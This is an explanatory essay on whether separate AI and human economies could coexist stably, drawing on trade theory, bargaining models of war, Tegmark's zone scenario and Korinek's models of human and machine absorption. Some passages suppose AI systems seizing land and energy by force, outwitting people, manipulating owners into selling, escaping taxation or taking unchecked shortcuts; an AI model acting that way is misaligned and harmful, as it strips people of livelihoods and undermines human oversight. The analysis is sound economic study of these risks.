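# Would separate AI and human economies be a stable equilibrium or a transition?

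## What separate economies would mean, and what trade theory says about them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can buy, sell or contract with little human direction, usually on behalf of a person or firm. Some writers expect that agents will later trade mostly with one another, and that their economy will outgrow the human one without abolishing it. People would go on farming, building, teaching and nursing, and paying each other for it. The two economies would be separate in the sense that they would trade little or not at all with each other. This could be a stable equilibrium, meaning an arrangement that recovers from small breaches and that no party able to end it wants to end. Or it could be a transition, meaning an arrangement that gradually destroys the conditions it depends on.

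Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a speculative blog essay, imagines one company that uses steel to make mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each is the other's customer, and the pair can expand for as long as there is ore to mine. With algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run firms, such an economy has all the usual signs of growth, including new mines, roads and factories, without any person buying the final product. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that this economy would separate from the human one by itself. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and human investors ultimately own the shares. On this view, a machine economy of any size remains human property unless something goes wrong, for instance if control passes through a hundred layers of delegation and each drifts slightly from what the layer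 below wanted.

AI agents seem to trade without much prompting. In the experiments behind *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without any economic instructions, they produced things, exchanged resources and gave one another temporary support. The environments were small and artificial, so the experiments don't show whether anything similar would happen at the scale of an economy. Economists have so far explored that question mainly in models.

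### Why one economy might become two

An economy can be viewed as a network in which each person, firm or agent is a node and each trading relationship is a link. The more business two nodes do with each other, the thicker the link between them. National economies, and the internal economies of large firms, are regions with thick links inside and thinner links to the rest of the network. Where to draw a region's boundary is partly subjective.

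Everyone has something to gain from belonging to a larger market, because it supports specialised work and improvements that a smaller one would not. A heart surgeon who would be idle most of the time in a village of a hundred people can work full time in a city of a million. An improvement that saves a tenth of a cent per loaf is worth a million dollars to a company that bakes a billion loaves, but almost nothing to a village baker. If the economy split, both sides would lose some of their specialisation.

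The time and effort needed to use a link, however, favor separation. A contract with a human at one end takes reading, signing, identity checks and waiting, while two agents might settle the same business in a fraction of a second. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to widen that difference deliberately, with a payment system on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, so that agents would no longer need humans to open bank accounts, sign contracts or process payments. If links between agents come to take far less time and effort than links that include a person, business will move onto them, and the AI part of the network can separate from the rest without anyone deciding that it should. The two parts might stay formally connected, through shareholdings for example, while nearly all new business took place between agents. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and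 permeability, the ease with which money, goods and shocks cross from one side to the other, can vary considerably.

Two economies may also stay apart because neither has a reason to start trading first. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model two parties, A and B, that each divide their money between their own products and the other's, and work out where the money ends up in the long run. If B buys nothing from A, every dollar A spends on B's products never returns to A, so A does best to buy nothing from B. The same holds for B if A buys nothing. No trade is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing course alone, even where full trade would maximize their total welfare.

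In this model, B's goods must offer A much better value than A's own to break the deadlock. Suppose B spends all its money on A. A can keep nearly all the money circulating at home, or it can spend everything on B and hold, on average, half of the total. A gains from spending on B only if a dollar spent there brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent at home. With more than two parties, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which much more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to weaker agents, human or artificial. The result depends heavily on the assumption that each dollar always buys the same benefit. In a real market, a side's prices would probably fall if it was losing money, until buyers came back, so the doubling rule is best read as a warning that separation can persist even when both sides would be better off without it.

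### Comparative advantage

Why would an AI agent that does everything better than a person buy anything from one? The standard answer is comparative advantage: being able to make a good at a lower cost in other goods forgone than a trading partner can. Suppose an hour of an agent's time yields either 1,000 reports or 100 meals, and an hour of a person's time yields either 1 report or 2 meals. The agent is a thousand times better at reports and fifty times better at meals. But every meal the agent cooks costs it 10 reports, and every meal the person cooks costs her half a report. (Agents do not eat. The meals stand for anything that agents want and people can supply.)

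Any price between 0.5 and 10 reports per meal leaves both better off. Below 0.5, the person would do better to write her own reports, and above 10, the agent would do better to cook. At a price of 4, she can cook for an hour and sell her two meals for 8 reports, when she could have written only one in that time. The agent gives 8 reports for the two meals, when it could have written 20 in the time it would have needed to cook them.

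The agent saves little time by trading, though. Cooking two meals would take it 72 seconds. Even at a price barely above half a report per meal, it would spend about 4 seconds writing reports in exchange for them, so a full hour of the person's work saves it at most 68 seconds. If finding her, explaining the order and checking the food takes longer than that, no trade happens. This doesn't contradict the theory of comparative advantage, because the simple version leaves out the time and effort of arranging a trade. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* gives a real case in which there is room for a bargain, but people don't hire ants. By its estimate, a colony could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for roughly $5 a day, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge.

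Comparative advantage also leaves the price undecided within a range, and where it falls depends partly on the trading partners' relative size. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, notes that a large enough partner makes both goods, and its own opportunity costs set their relative price. In the example, if the AI economy wanted more meals than all of humanity could cook, agents would cook the rest, and a meal would sell for the 10 reports an agent gives up to cook it. The person would then earn 20 reports an hour. That is excellent for her income but less good for her security, because the agents could cook the meals themselves at the same opportunity cost and so would lose nothing if the trade stopped. Economists disagree about whether agents would keep hiring people at all, and at what wage.

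The forum post *Can homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's?* asks whether a closed human economy would need strong coordination to stop its members from trading with outsiders, or whether they would trade locally out of self-interest. By the same arithmetic, every cook has a reason to sell to agents who offer four reports for a meal, because a meal is worth only half a report inside the human economy. Complete closure therefore needs a rule against outside trade, unless transaction costs cancel the gain or the agents want nothing that people make.

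### The income a group can fall back on

If trade stops or never starts, a group lives in autarky, which means it produces everything it consumes. Its autarky income is what it can produce for itself with the land, energy and tools it keeps. This income is a floor, because the group can refuse any offer that would leave it worse off. A group that could feed and house itself before a new trading partner appeared can still do so afterwards. In the example, an agent that offers the person a bad price can at worst leave her with the 1 report or 2 meals an hour she produces herself.

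Restrepo gives a formal version of the argument for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that computers can do all the work people now do. If a small share of the workforce moved into a "no-AGI zone" and produced as everyone did before AGI, the zone would yield the old wage for each worker. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their current wage. Because a competitive market already gets the most it can out of its resources, the move cannot raise total output, so total wages now must be at least as high as total wages before. This result applies to workers as a group, and those in particular trades can still lose badly. It also assumes that production can shrink with the workforce without reducing output per worker, which is a fair assumption for a zone of a billion people but a poor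 one for a village too small to support specialists such as heart surgeons.

The more serious condition concerns what people need besides their own labour. Restrepo's argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He accepts that it breaks down if production also relies on other finite resources, or fixed factors, such as land, because the zone then has to compete for them with the AI economy. A farmer who owns her field can ignore what a data-centre company would pay for it, but if she rents, her rent will rise to the highest bid when the lease runs out, and her autarky income may fall to nothing even though nobody has broken a law. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and the returns to scarce resources would still rise when taken together, since people own these resources "just as we own labor".

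That reply depends entirely on ownership. A new partner cannot make a group poorer merely by offering to trade if the group keeps its land, energy and tools. It can make the group poorer by taking, taxing or poisoning these, or by outbidding members who never owned any. Tools have to include knowledge, because people who have bought their grain from agents for thirty years may still own their fields but have no one left who can work them.

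### Three grades of stability

An income floor makes separation bearable for the weaker side but does not necessarily make it last. Whether the arrangement counts as stable depends on the test. The least demanding test, which covers only the present, is that nobody able to end the arrangement would gain by doing so now. A stricter test also requires the arrangement to recover from small breaches. If an AI-run mine poisons a river or a human saboteur cuts a power line, the injured side must receive compensation and the old terms must resume, without a round of reprisals. The strictest test requires the arrangement to survive a growing gap in power between the two sides.

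An arrangement can pass the first two tests for decades and still fail the last. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) ask how self-enforcing institutions can bring about their own demise. Part of their answer is the quasi-parameter, a condition that people can treat as fixed from one year to the next but that the institution slowly changes. For two separate economies, the most obvious quasi-parameter is their relative size.

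To illustrate how fast the balance between the two economies could shift, suppose the human economy starts with 99 per cent of all output and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the AI economy starts with 1 per cent and grows by 30 per cent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | AI output for each unit of human output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 121 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 144 | 146 | 1 |
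| 30 | 179 | 2,620 | 15 |
| 50 | 266 | 498,000 | 1,900 |

For the first decade the AI economy looks small next to the human one. The two are equal after about 19 years, and after 50 the AI economy is roughly 1,900 times larger. Neither economy takes anything from the other in this table, and people end up 2.7 times as rich as they began, but their share of total output falls to about 0.05 per cent. Slower AI growth postpones the crossing but does not prevent it; at 10 per cent a year it takes about 61 years. The bottom row is doubtful, because an economy that grew half a million-fold on a single planet would need a great deal of land and energy, some of which people are using.

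The forum post *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* makes the optimistic case that separation between humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, would be stable. The argument is that a superintelligence would come to want things that people barely value and would find vastly more matter and energy in space than on Earth, so fighting people over resources would be a waste of effort. Commenters objected that Earth's resources are the easiest to reach for anything that starts there, and that a maturing system might do enormous damage before it learned to do without them. The post's author agreed that the transition "would be extremely dangerous" and that the model fails if AI runs short of resources early on. The argument is therefore about where things might eventually settle, and gives no assurance that people would survive the transition.

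### Why a growing gap can undo a good bargain

The AI economy could promise to leave human land alone, and people could promise not to interfere with the AI economy. This deal would let both sides avoid a fight, but it may not last, because a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour a deal later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out this commitment problem for states. Because war destroys things, there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting, but it is of little use if one side will have both the power and the incentive to reopen it.

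In Fearon's simplest illustration, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without an effective sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. When power is shifting, a declining state may attack even though it does not expect to be attacked, because, Fearon writes, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. This can happen without misunderstanding, greed or malice on either side. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it believed that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more.

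Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a single mechanism explains several of Fearon's cases. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. For example, two sides might dispute a territory that yields 1 unit a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.9, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 a year. Next year its chances will drop to 0.5. From then on the rising side can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 a year, from a war and will settle for no less, which leaves the declining side with at most 0.6. If the declining side cares enough about the future, it will fight now, even if it is offered the whole territory for the year in between. If its chances dropped only to 0.7, it could keep as much as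 0.76 by waiting, and peace would hold.

So slower change is safer, but it may only change how the weaker side loses. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's about bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each slice of territory shifts the balance only a little, the two sides never fight. Instead, one side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other indifferent between giving way and going to war. Land and energy would strengthen an AI economy in much the same way, and a human government that leased them out a little at a time might never reach a point where refusing was worth the consequences.

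In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects severe commitment problems, because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump unpredictably, and may eventually be used to improve AI itself. He adds that a rising power has less reason to renegotiate when it trades productively with the other side. Separate economies would have little or no such trade, almost by definition, so each side would have less to lose from a conflict, though separation might also leave them with fewer things to fight over.

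Goldstein does not extend the model to extreme gaps in power, where the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a conflict and so has little reason to bargain. A 1,900 to 1 ratio in output may well be that extreme, although output is not the same as military power. If so, the weaker side's safety would depend on what the stronger side happened to want, or on some restraint put in place earlier. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, and Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities. Either measure would have to be adopted while the weaker side can still insist on it. The other remedy is the sheriff, a third party strong enough to punish whoever breaks the deal. Between people and AIs, that role would fall to courts, police forces and governments, but it is unclear whom they would answer to after fifty years of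 growth like that in the table.

Any claim that two such economies could last side by side therefore rests on three assumptions. The first is that AIs either don't want what people own enough to take it or have their own reasons to leave it alone. The second is that someone enforces human property rights, since autarky income protects only people who keep their land, energy and tools. The third is that people have enough influence over whoever makes and enforces property laws to keep those protections in place. The same assumptions can be examined in historical cases without AIs by asking what the stronger side wanted, who enforced the weaker side's property rights, and how much political influence the weaker side had.

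## Two pictures of a segregated world: Tegmark's zones and Korinek's machine-only economy

The physicist Max Tegmark and the economist Anton Korinek each describe a world in which machines do business mainly with other machines. Tegmark tells a story about a peaceful division of the Earth, and Korinek builds a mathematical model. In both, what happens to people depends mostly on who owns the land and energy.

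### Tegmark's three zones

In the "libertarian utopia" scenario of *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), the machine zones contain enormous robot-run factories and computing centres but no biological life. Computers, robots and people share the mixed zones, where many people have rebuilt their bodies with technology or copied their minds into computers. Residents of the human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and all machines with general intelligence at or above human level. Life there is much like life today, but with most poverty and disease gone. Only a small fraction of humanity chooses to live in these zones.

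The arrangement depends on property rights. Many competing superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, and nobody else can challenge their power. They have agreed to a system whose only rule is to protect private property, including people's. The human-only zones exist because groups of people joined together early on and banned the sale of property in their zones to non-humans.

People in the human-only zones earn a living from one another. Their economy has little to do with the machines' economy, apart from an occasional machine invention simple enough for them to understand and copy. They are vastly poorer than the AIs but better off than most people today. In the mixed zones, most landowners live as rentiers, having sold a small part of their land to AIs in return for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants. Land is the only thing people own that the machines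 want to buy, and it is so expensive compared with everything else that selling a small plot is enough to retire on.

The two livelihoods are hard to reconcile. Tegmark says people in the human-only zones have nothing to sell that the machines need, but they have land, which is worth just as much to an AI when its owner refuses to sell. The incomes in the mixed zones raise the commitment problem again, because the seller gives up land that the buyer would otherwise have had to take by force, in return for payments that the buyer can later stop. People who never owned land have nothing to exchange, and Tegmark accepts that some people could end up in squalor or indentured servitude.

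Tegmark also doubts that the arrangement would last. He sees no reason why many superintelligences should stay in balance for millennia when they could merge, or the smartest could take over. It is also unclear why they would respect the property of people they don't need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs will respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark replies that people show no such gratitude to their DNA, since they use birth control to avoid passing it on.

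Even AIs that never broke the rule could end up with much of the land. They could persuade owners to sell in exchange for a life of luxury, and entice residents of the human-only zones to campaign for lifting the ban. Someone who opposed AI on principle might still sell a field to save a sick child. Birth rates could also fall without any interference from AIs, as they have in Japan and Germany, and humans might die out in a few millennia.

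In this world the AIs are richer than their human neighbours and are the only police. People make the rules inside their own zones but have no say in the agreement among AIs that protects the zones from outside.

### Korinek's model

Economics textbooks usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats the two alike. Both absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply services such as labour. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." Both also behave in ways that an economist can describe as pursuing a goal, and the comparison does not require machines to be conscious.

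Total output, Y, depends on three inputs:

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

L_h and L_m are the amounts of labour that humans and machines supply, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. T is a fixed factor, such as land or energy. F stands for the technology that turns these inputs into output. The market clears when the two groups together absorb everything that they produce:

X_h + X_m = Y

Here X_h is what all humans absorb and X_m is what all machines absorb. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) applied this division to the American economy of 2018. He counted consumption (68 per cent of gross domestic product) as human absorption, investment (18 per cent) as machine absorption, and government spending (17 per cent) as shared. The sum exceeds 100 per cent because the country imported more than it exported. The machine figure includes new houses, which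 are for people, but Korinek thinks it is still much too low, because companies record most of what their AI systems absorb as ordinary business expenses.

The absorption frontier is the set of all steady-state combinations of human and machine numbers. In a steady state, humans and machines absorb just enough to keep their numbers constant. Suppose there are 100 units of energy a year, and a person needs 1 unit to live while a machine needs 0.1 to run. The energy can support 100 people and no machines, 50 people and 500 machines, or 1,000 machines and no people. This is the competitive range of the frontier, where each additional person displaces ten machines.

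Machines that produce enough can instead make room for more people. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek works through an economy in which people and machines live on a single good, which they make by combining their labour with the fixed factor:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

The number α is the fixed factor's share of output. Suppose α is one half and T is 100 units of energy, so that output is the square root of the product of energy and total work. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of goods. A machine does half as much work but needs only 0.1 units of goods.

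| Steady state | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As many people as possible | 156 | 938 | 250 |
| No people | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |

Starting from the top row, each added machine at first produces more than it uses, and the surplus supports extra people. This symbiotic range ends at 938 machines, where one more machine would add only enough to cover its own upkeep. Beyond that point, adding machines reduces the number of people. The machines in this example do five times as much work per unit of upkeep as people do. They must do more than twice as much to support any extra people, because an extra worker of either kind adds only half the average output.

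A change in technology can end a symbiosis. Korinek's example is horses, which lived in symbiosis with people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms.

### Who gets the energy

The frontier shows which combinations are possible, and control of resources determines which one occurs. In the simple case with 100 units of energy, suppose a person's work earns $20,000 a year and a machine's earns $5,000. A person who lives on wages can offer at most $20,000 for a unit of energy. The same unit runs ten machines, which together earn $50,000, so the machines can outbid the person even though each earns only a quarter as much. If machines are cheap to copy, competition among them pushes the price up to $50,000, and nobody who depends on wages can buy any energy.

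Energy sells for $50,000 a unit in every case, but who survives depends on who owns it. If 100 people own one unit each, they can all keep their units and live, and no machine runs. If 20 people own five units each, they can keep 20 units for themselves and sell the other 80 to 800 machines, for $200,000 a year per owner. The other 80 people get nothing unless the owners choose to support them. If machines own all the energy, 1,000 machines run and no people survive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which models cheap automated goods alongside scarce resources, makes the general point that without a term for ownership, such a model describes demand but not who receives the income from scarcity.

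That paper also qualifies Tegmark's claim that land would become astronomically expensive. Cheap machine-made goods raise the price of fixed resources only if buyers lose interest in extra goods quickly enough to spend less on them in total, which leaves more money to bid for land. If lower prices lead buyers to spend more on goods, the price of land falls. Machines that seek to expand without limit would change this, since they would need more land and energy however cheap other things became.

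In the symbiotic example, people need income from ownership even when the economy supports as many people as it can. With 156 people and 938 machines, a person's work adds only 0.2 units of goods, a fifth of what she needs to live. The other 0.8 comes from owning the energy. Korinek reads this outcome as either people owning everything, including the machines, or the machines being "emancipated but broke", free to work for themselves but earning only enough to cover their upkeep.

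Machines could get resources of their own in several ways. They might start with property, or accumulate it because they are more productive and more patient than people. They might also get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gives the example of a computer virus, which takes resources without buying them.

### An economy with no human customers

Korinek rejects as a fallacy the common objection that companies would have nobody to sell to if machines did all the work and people had no wages. In the bottom row of the table, 5,000 machines produce 500 units of goods and absorb all 500, so the market clears even though humans absorb nothing. A machine that pays for electricity, chips and repairs is a customer like any other, as in the loop between steelmakers and mining companies in *Ascended Economy?*. The model shows that such an economy could function,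 but not how today's firms, which have human shareholders, would turn into one.

Humans and machines could also face very different conditions in the same market. Human needs take a lot of human labour to meet, while the price of what machines need falls much faster than the price of what people need. Economic growth and real interest rates are therefore higher when adjusted for the prices of what machines buy than when adjusted for the prices of what people buy. Some separation could show up in the statistics well before the two groups stopped trading.

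Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz analyzed this competition in a 2019 paper. Their reasoning follows Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce resources stop it. They ask what would happen if people could not, or did not, assert ownership over highly capable AIs. Machines would get better at producing goods, and also at turning goods into more machines, because a dollar buys more computing power every few years. The food and housing needed to raise a person would hardly change.

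At first people would benefit, since they have little use for most of the scarce things machines need, such as silicon. As the machines multiplied, they would compete for land and energy and push prices beyond what most people could afford. The human population could then shrink without a famine, if enough couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

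In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek summarizes related work with Stiglitz on machines that fully replace workers. If people can produce more of every input besides labor, workers need not lose, even though their share of total income falls to zero. If production also needs a factor in fixed supply, such as land, its owners end up with all the gains and workers are worse off. The extra land and energy that Restrepo expects AI to provide would only postpone that outcome, because a population that keeps multiplying eventually reaches the next limit.

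Under Korinek's "Iron Law", from the same slides as the single-good economy, the human population and the value of human work fall towards zero if machine productivity keeps growing, unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the income from the fixed factors and AIs have no property rights. The second is that the resources needed to make human necessities are worthless to AIs. The third is that AIs need something that only human labour can help to make. Tegmark's scenario meets none of these conditions, because its machines own property, want land and can do all human work better and more cheaply.

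The decline might also be more sudden than the Malthusian story suggests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economy that appears to be booming while agents absorb resources that could otherwise go to human consumption and reinvestment. Agents take shortcuts that nobody checks, hidden weaknesses build up, and then many connected agents fail at once. The model also has a stable regime, in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and greatly increase human consumption, but it lasts only if people can still verify what the agents do.

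### Efficient for whom?

A well-functioning market does not rule out the worst of these outcomes. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The case with 20 energy owners is efficient in this sense even though most of the population dies, because the other 80 people cannot get any energy unless the owners give up income.

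Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, adds the question of whose losses count. Perrier's version of the theorem classifies each AI system as a tool, a delegate that acts for someone else, an agent or a welfare subject. People always count, but AI systems count only if they are agents or welfare subjects. This classification can change which outcome is efficient even when nothing physical differs. For example, a person might need a unit of energy that ten machines are using for their own purposes. If the machines are tools, moving the energy to the person helps her and harms nobody who counts, so leaving it with them would be wasteful. If they are agents, moving it would harm all ten, so leaving the person without it is efficient.

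The theorem also requires conditions that AI makes harder to satisfy. An agent that shops for a person must value purchases as she does, or the price system must account for the difference. Perrier shows that if the agent's valuation of every affordable purchase is within 5 points of hers, she loses at most 10 points. Buyers must be able to tell genuine goods from fakes, which becomes difficult when AI can produce convincing certificates for both. Any manipulation of others' beliefs or wishes must be compensated or regulated.

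The ban on manipulation applies to Tegmark's land sales. If an AI persuades a family to want a life of luxury more than its farm, the sale is voluntary and the market clears, but the theorem no longer applies, so it doesn't show whether the result is good or bad. People can therefore lose their land even when the market works exactly as intended, and they would need some protection outside the market to keep it.

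### Three remedies and what would keep them in force

Korinek lists three policies for a long-run race between people and machines. The most familiar is a subsistence income, a regular payment that covers what people need to live. In the energy example, a government that owned all 100 units could sell them to the highest bidders and divide the $5 million equally. Each of the 100 people would receive $50,000, the price of the one unit she needs. But if better machines pushed the price to $80,000, a fixed payment of $50,000 plus $20,000 in wages would no longer cover it. The payment has to rise with the price of scarce resources, so someone must keep collecting more from the machine economy.

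Today's tax systems are poorly suited to this because they rely mainly on labour income and human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect advanced AI to erode both. Once autonomous systems absorb a growing share of output themselves, a tax on what people buy misses most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore analyse taxing the systems directly, which they treat as a harvesting problem. A heavy tax now leaves a smaller machine economy to tax later, just as overfishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed. The best rate depends on how much people discount the future. The analysis assumes that the AI systems cannot refuse to pay, but an AI economy hundreds of times larger than the human one might be able to.

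The "human reservation" requires less ongoing intervention. People start out owning some of the land and energy, and the law forbids them to transfer it to AIs, so they can keep using it however high its market price rises. Because energy is used up when consumed, they would need a permanent right to a yearly amount. Tegmark's human-only zones are a reservation of this kind, although their residents create them themselves. A reservation works only for people who hold a share, so a society in which a few people own most of the land would first have to divide some of it up.

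The restriction is necessary because people would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than AIs, and AIs could offer more for resources because they can earn more from them. The temptation grows over time. In the energy example, a person gives up $50,000 a year by keeping her unit, and she would give up $500,000 if machines became ten times as productive. Members would therefore put the most pressure on a reservation when they need it most, and parliament could repeal the ban. A ban on sales does not prevent seizure either, and the proposal assumes that superintelligent AIs would not cancel human property rights. A reservation needs an outside protector as well as internal discipline, as the history of land reserved for Native Americans shows.

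Korinek's other proposal is to steer technological progress. People could favour machines that run on resources humans don't need, technologies that expand the supply of energy, or technologies that keep human labour essential to something AIs want. Steering could create the conditions for the Iron Law's exceptions, so that people would not have to rely on a payment or a ban. But it has to start while people still decide what to build, and every major developer has to take part, including those that could earn more by replacing workers altogether. If AIs later take over the research, they can invent substitutes for whatever human labour they still need.

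## Whether AIs would go on trading with human workers

A person who owns no land, energy or machines has only her work to sell. Whether she can live alongside an AI economy depends on whether AI agents, or the people who own them, would buy that work and how much they would pay. Economists on both sides of this dispute accept comparative advantage but disagree about which resource would run short first. Their predictions range from wages far above today's to wages that don't cover food.

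### Smith's case for well-paid work

Noah Smith, of the economics blog Noahpinion, makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but it runs on computing power, or compute, which is limited at any moment. In his example, one unit of compute can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. As long as there is engineering left to do, using the unit for the appointment produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

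Smith doesn't think cheaper compute would change this. He argues that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and wants more from AI, so the best use of each unit of compute becomes more valuable. If average income reached $10 million, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor or $300 for a haircut.

The record on the value of compute is mixed. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so fast. Patel pointed out, however, that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. As models improve, the same chip can do more valuable work.

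Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, sets out when Smith's protection would fail. In his model, a task pays only if someone solves it, and AI solves some fraction of them. As long as there is too little compute to attempt every worthwhile task, everyone has work, because each person saves some compute. If compute outgrows the supply of tasks and AI can work without a human, everyone less capable than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever controls the tasks.

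Businesses can create new tasks, however, by turning a messy need into a job with clear instructions and a way to check the result. Suppose each solved task pays $100 and AI solves 80 per cent of them. If setting up a task costs $30, businesses will keep adding tasks until all the compute is in use and rents for $50 a task. If it costs $80 or more, they will add none, and idle compute will become free. Garicano concludes that people will be displaced as horses were only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available tasks, and new tasks are too expensive to set up. On this view, an agent economy that kept inventing work for itself would help human workers by keeping compute scarce. But Garicano's model leaves out food and energy, so a positive wage could still be too low to live on.

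### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett gave the best-known argument for the opposite outcome in a January 2025 article for Epoch AI. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. His argument treats AI that can do any job as an enormous addition to the workforce. It uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard textbook formula, which looks like this when it includes land:

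Y = A K^a T^b L^(1−a−b)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, T is land, and L is combined human and artificial labour. The exponents a and b are the shares of income that go to capital and land. If the other inputs stay the same, each extra worker adds less to output than the last, so the wage falls.

Suppose capital's share of output (a) is 0.3, land's share (b) is 0.1, and AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000. If capital and land stay fixed, the wage falls to about 6 per cent of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and technology that doubled output from the same inputs would restore it. Barnett replies that invention must eventually run into limits, and that wages would crash when it did. He notes that comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it shows who should do which job but not what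 the job pays.

The same formula that halves the wage implies a much larger fall in how much land a wage can rent. With a thousand times as many workers on the same land, a year's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Someone who could once have rented ten hectares can now afford a plot ten metres square. Better technology does not change this, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion, though technology that lets people live on less land would help, for example by growing food in factories.

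The weak point in Barnett's argument is the assumption that AI replaces people perfectly. Earlier machines took over much work while wages rose. The relevant measure is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily employers swap people for AI when their relative costs change. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that adding AI raises wages as long as this elasticity is below about 3, and lowers labour's share of income once it is above 1. Between those values, wages rise while labour's share falls. The United States may already be in that range. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share there fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, and further automation would still raise average wages.

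Barnett's assumption corresponds to an infinite elasticity, which past automation never came close to. Trammell told Patel that no product has yet been fully automated if one counts everyone along the supply chain. About half of the value of even American computers and electronics goes to labour. History therefore shows that partial automation can raise wages, but not what happens when machines can do the last remaining jobs.

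### The energy a worker needs

Smith's argument depends on a shortage of compute, which people do not need, and Barnett's depends on a shortage of something that both people and AIs need. The earlier example, in which an agent could produce 1,000 reports or 100 meals an hour, shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the energy needed to sustain a person for an hour, including the energy to grow her food and heat her home, could run an agent for a tenth of an hour.

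| Use of the same energy | Reports | or meals |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of a person's work | 1 | 2 |
| A tenth of an hour of an agent's work | 100 | 10 |

Even at the best price she could hope for, 10 reports a meal, the person earns only 20 reports an hour. An agent could pay up to 100 reports for the energy that keeps her alive. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and both sides would still gain from trading meals for reports at some price, but she can't afford the energy she needs to cook.

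If she owns the energy, she can live on it and ignore the agents' offers. If she owns twice as much as she needs, she could sell the spare half for up to 100 reports an hour, five times the most she could earn by working. As in Korinek's model, people survive by owning energy, and the wage makes little difference.

The example assumes that anyone with energy can get an agent to run on it. If chips are scarce, agents have to pay for chips too. An agent uses ten times as much energy in an hour as a person does, so a person with 20 reports to spend can outbid it for energy only if chip rental takes more than 800 of the agent's 1,000 reports, leaving it fewer than 200 for energy. Smith thinks that chips could remain a serious constraint, and cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But high chip rental also rewards anyone who finds a cheaper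 way to make chips, and an economy of capable agents would have plenty of engineers working on that.

Smith accepts that competition for energy could overturn his conclusion. When he reposted the essay, he wrote that the real danger is AI using up the land and energy that people need, and he called for some legal limit on data centres. He and Barnett therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both think wages alone might not keep people alive if AI can freely bid for scarce necessities.

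### A wage capped by the price of compute

Restrepo finds that if land and energy remain plentiful, wages stay positive even when computers can do all work, but can't rise above the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. If $30 of compute can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, no employer will pay her more than $30 for that hour. She will earn about that much unless she can do other work that takes more compute to replace.

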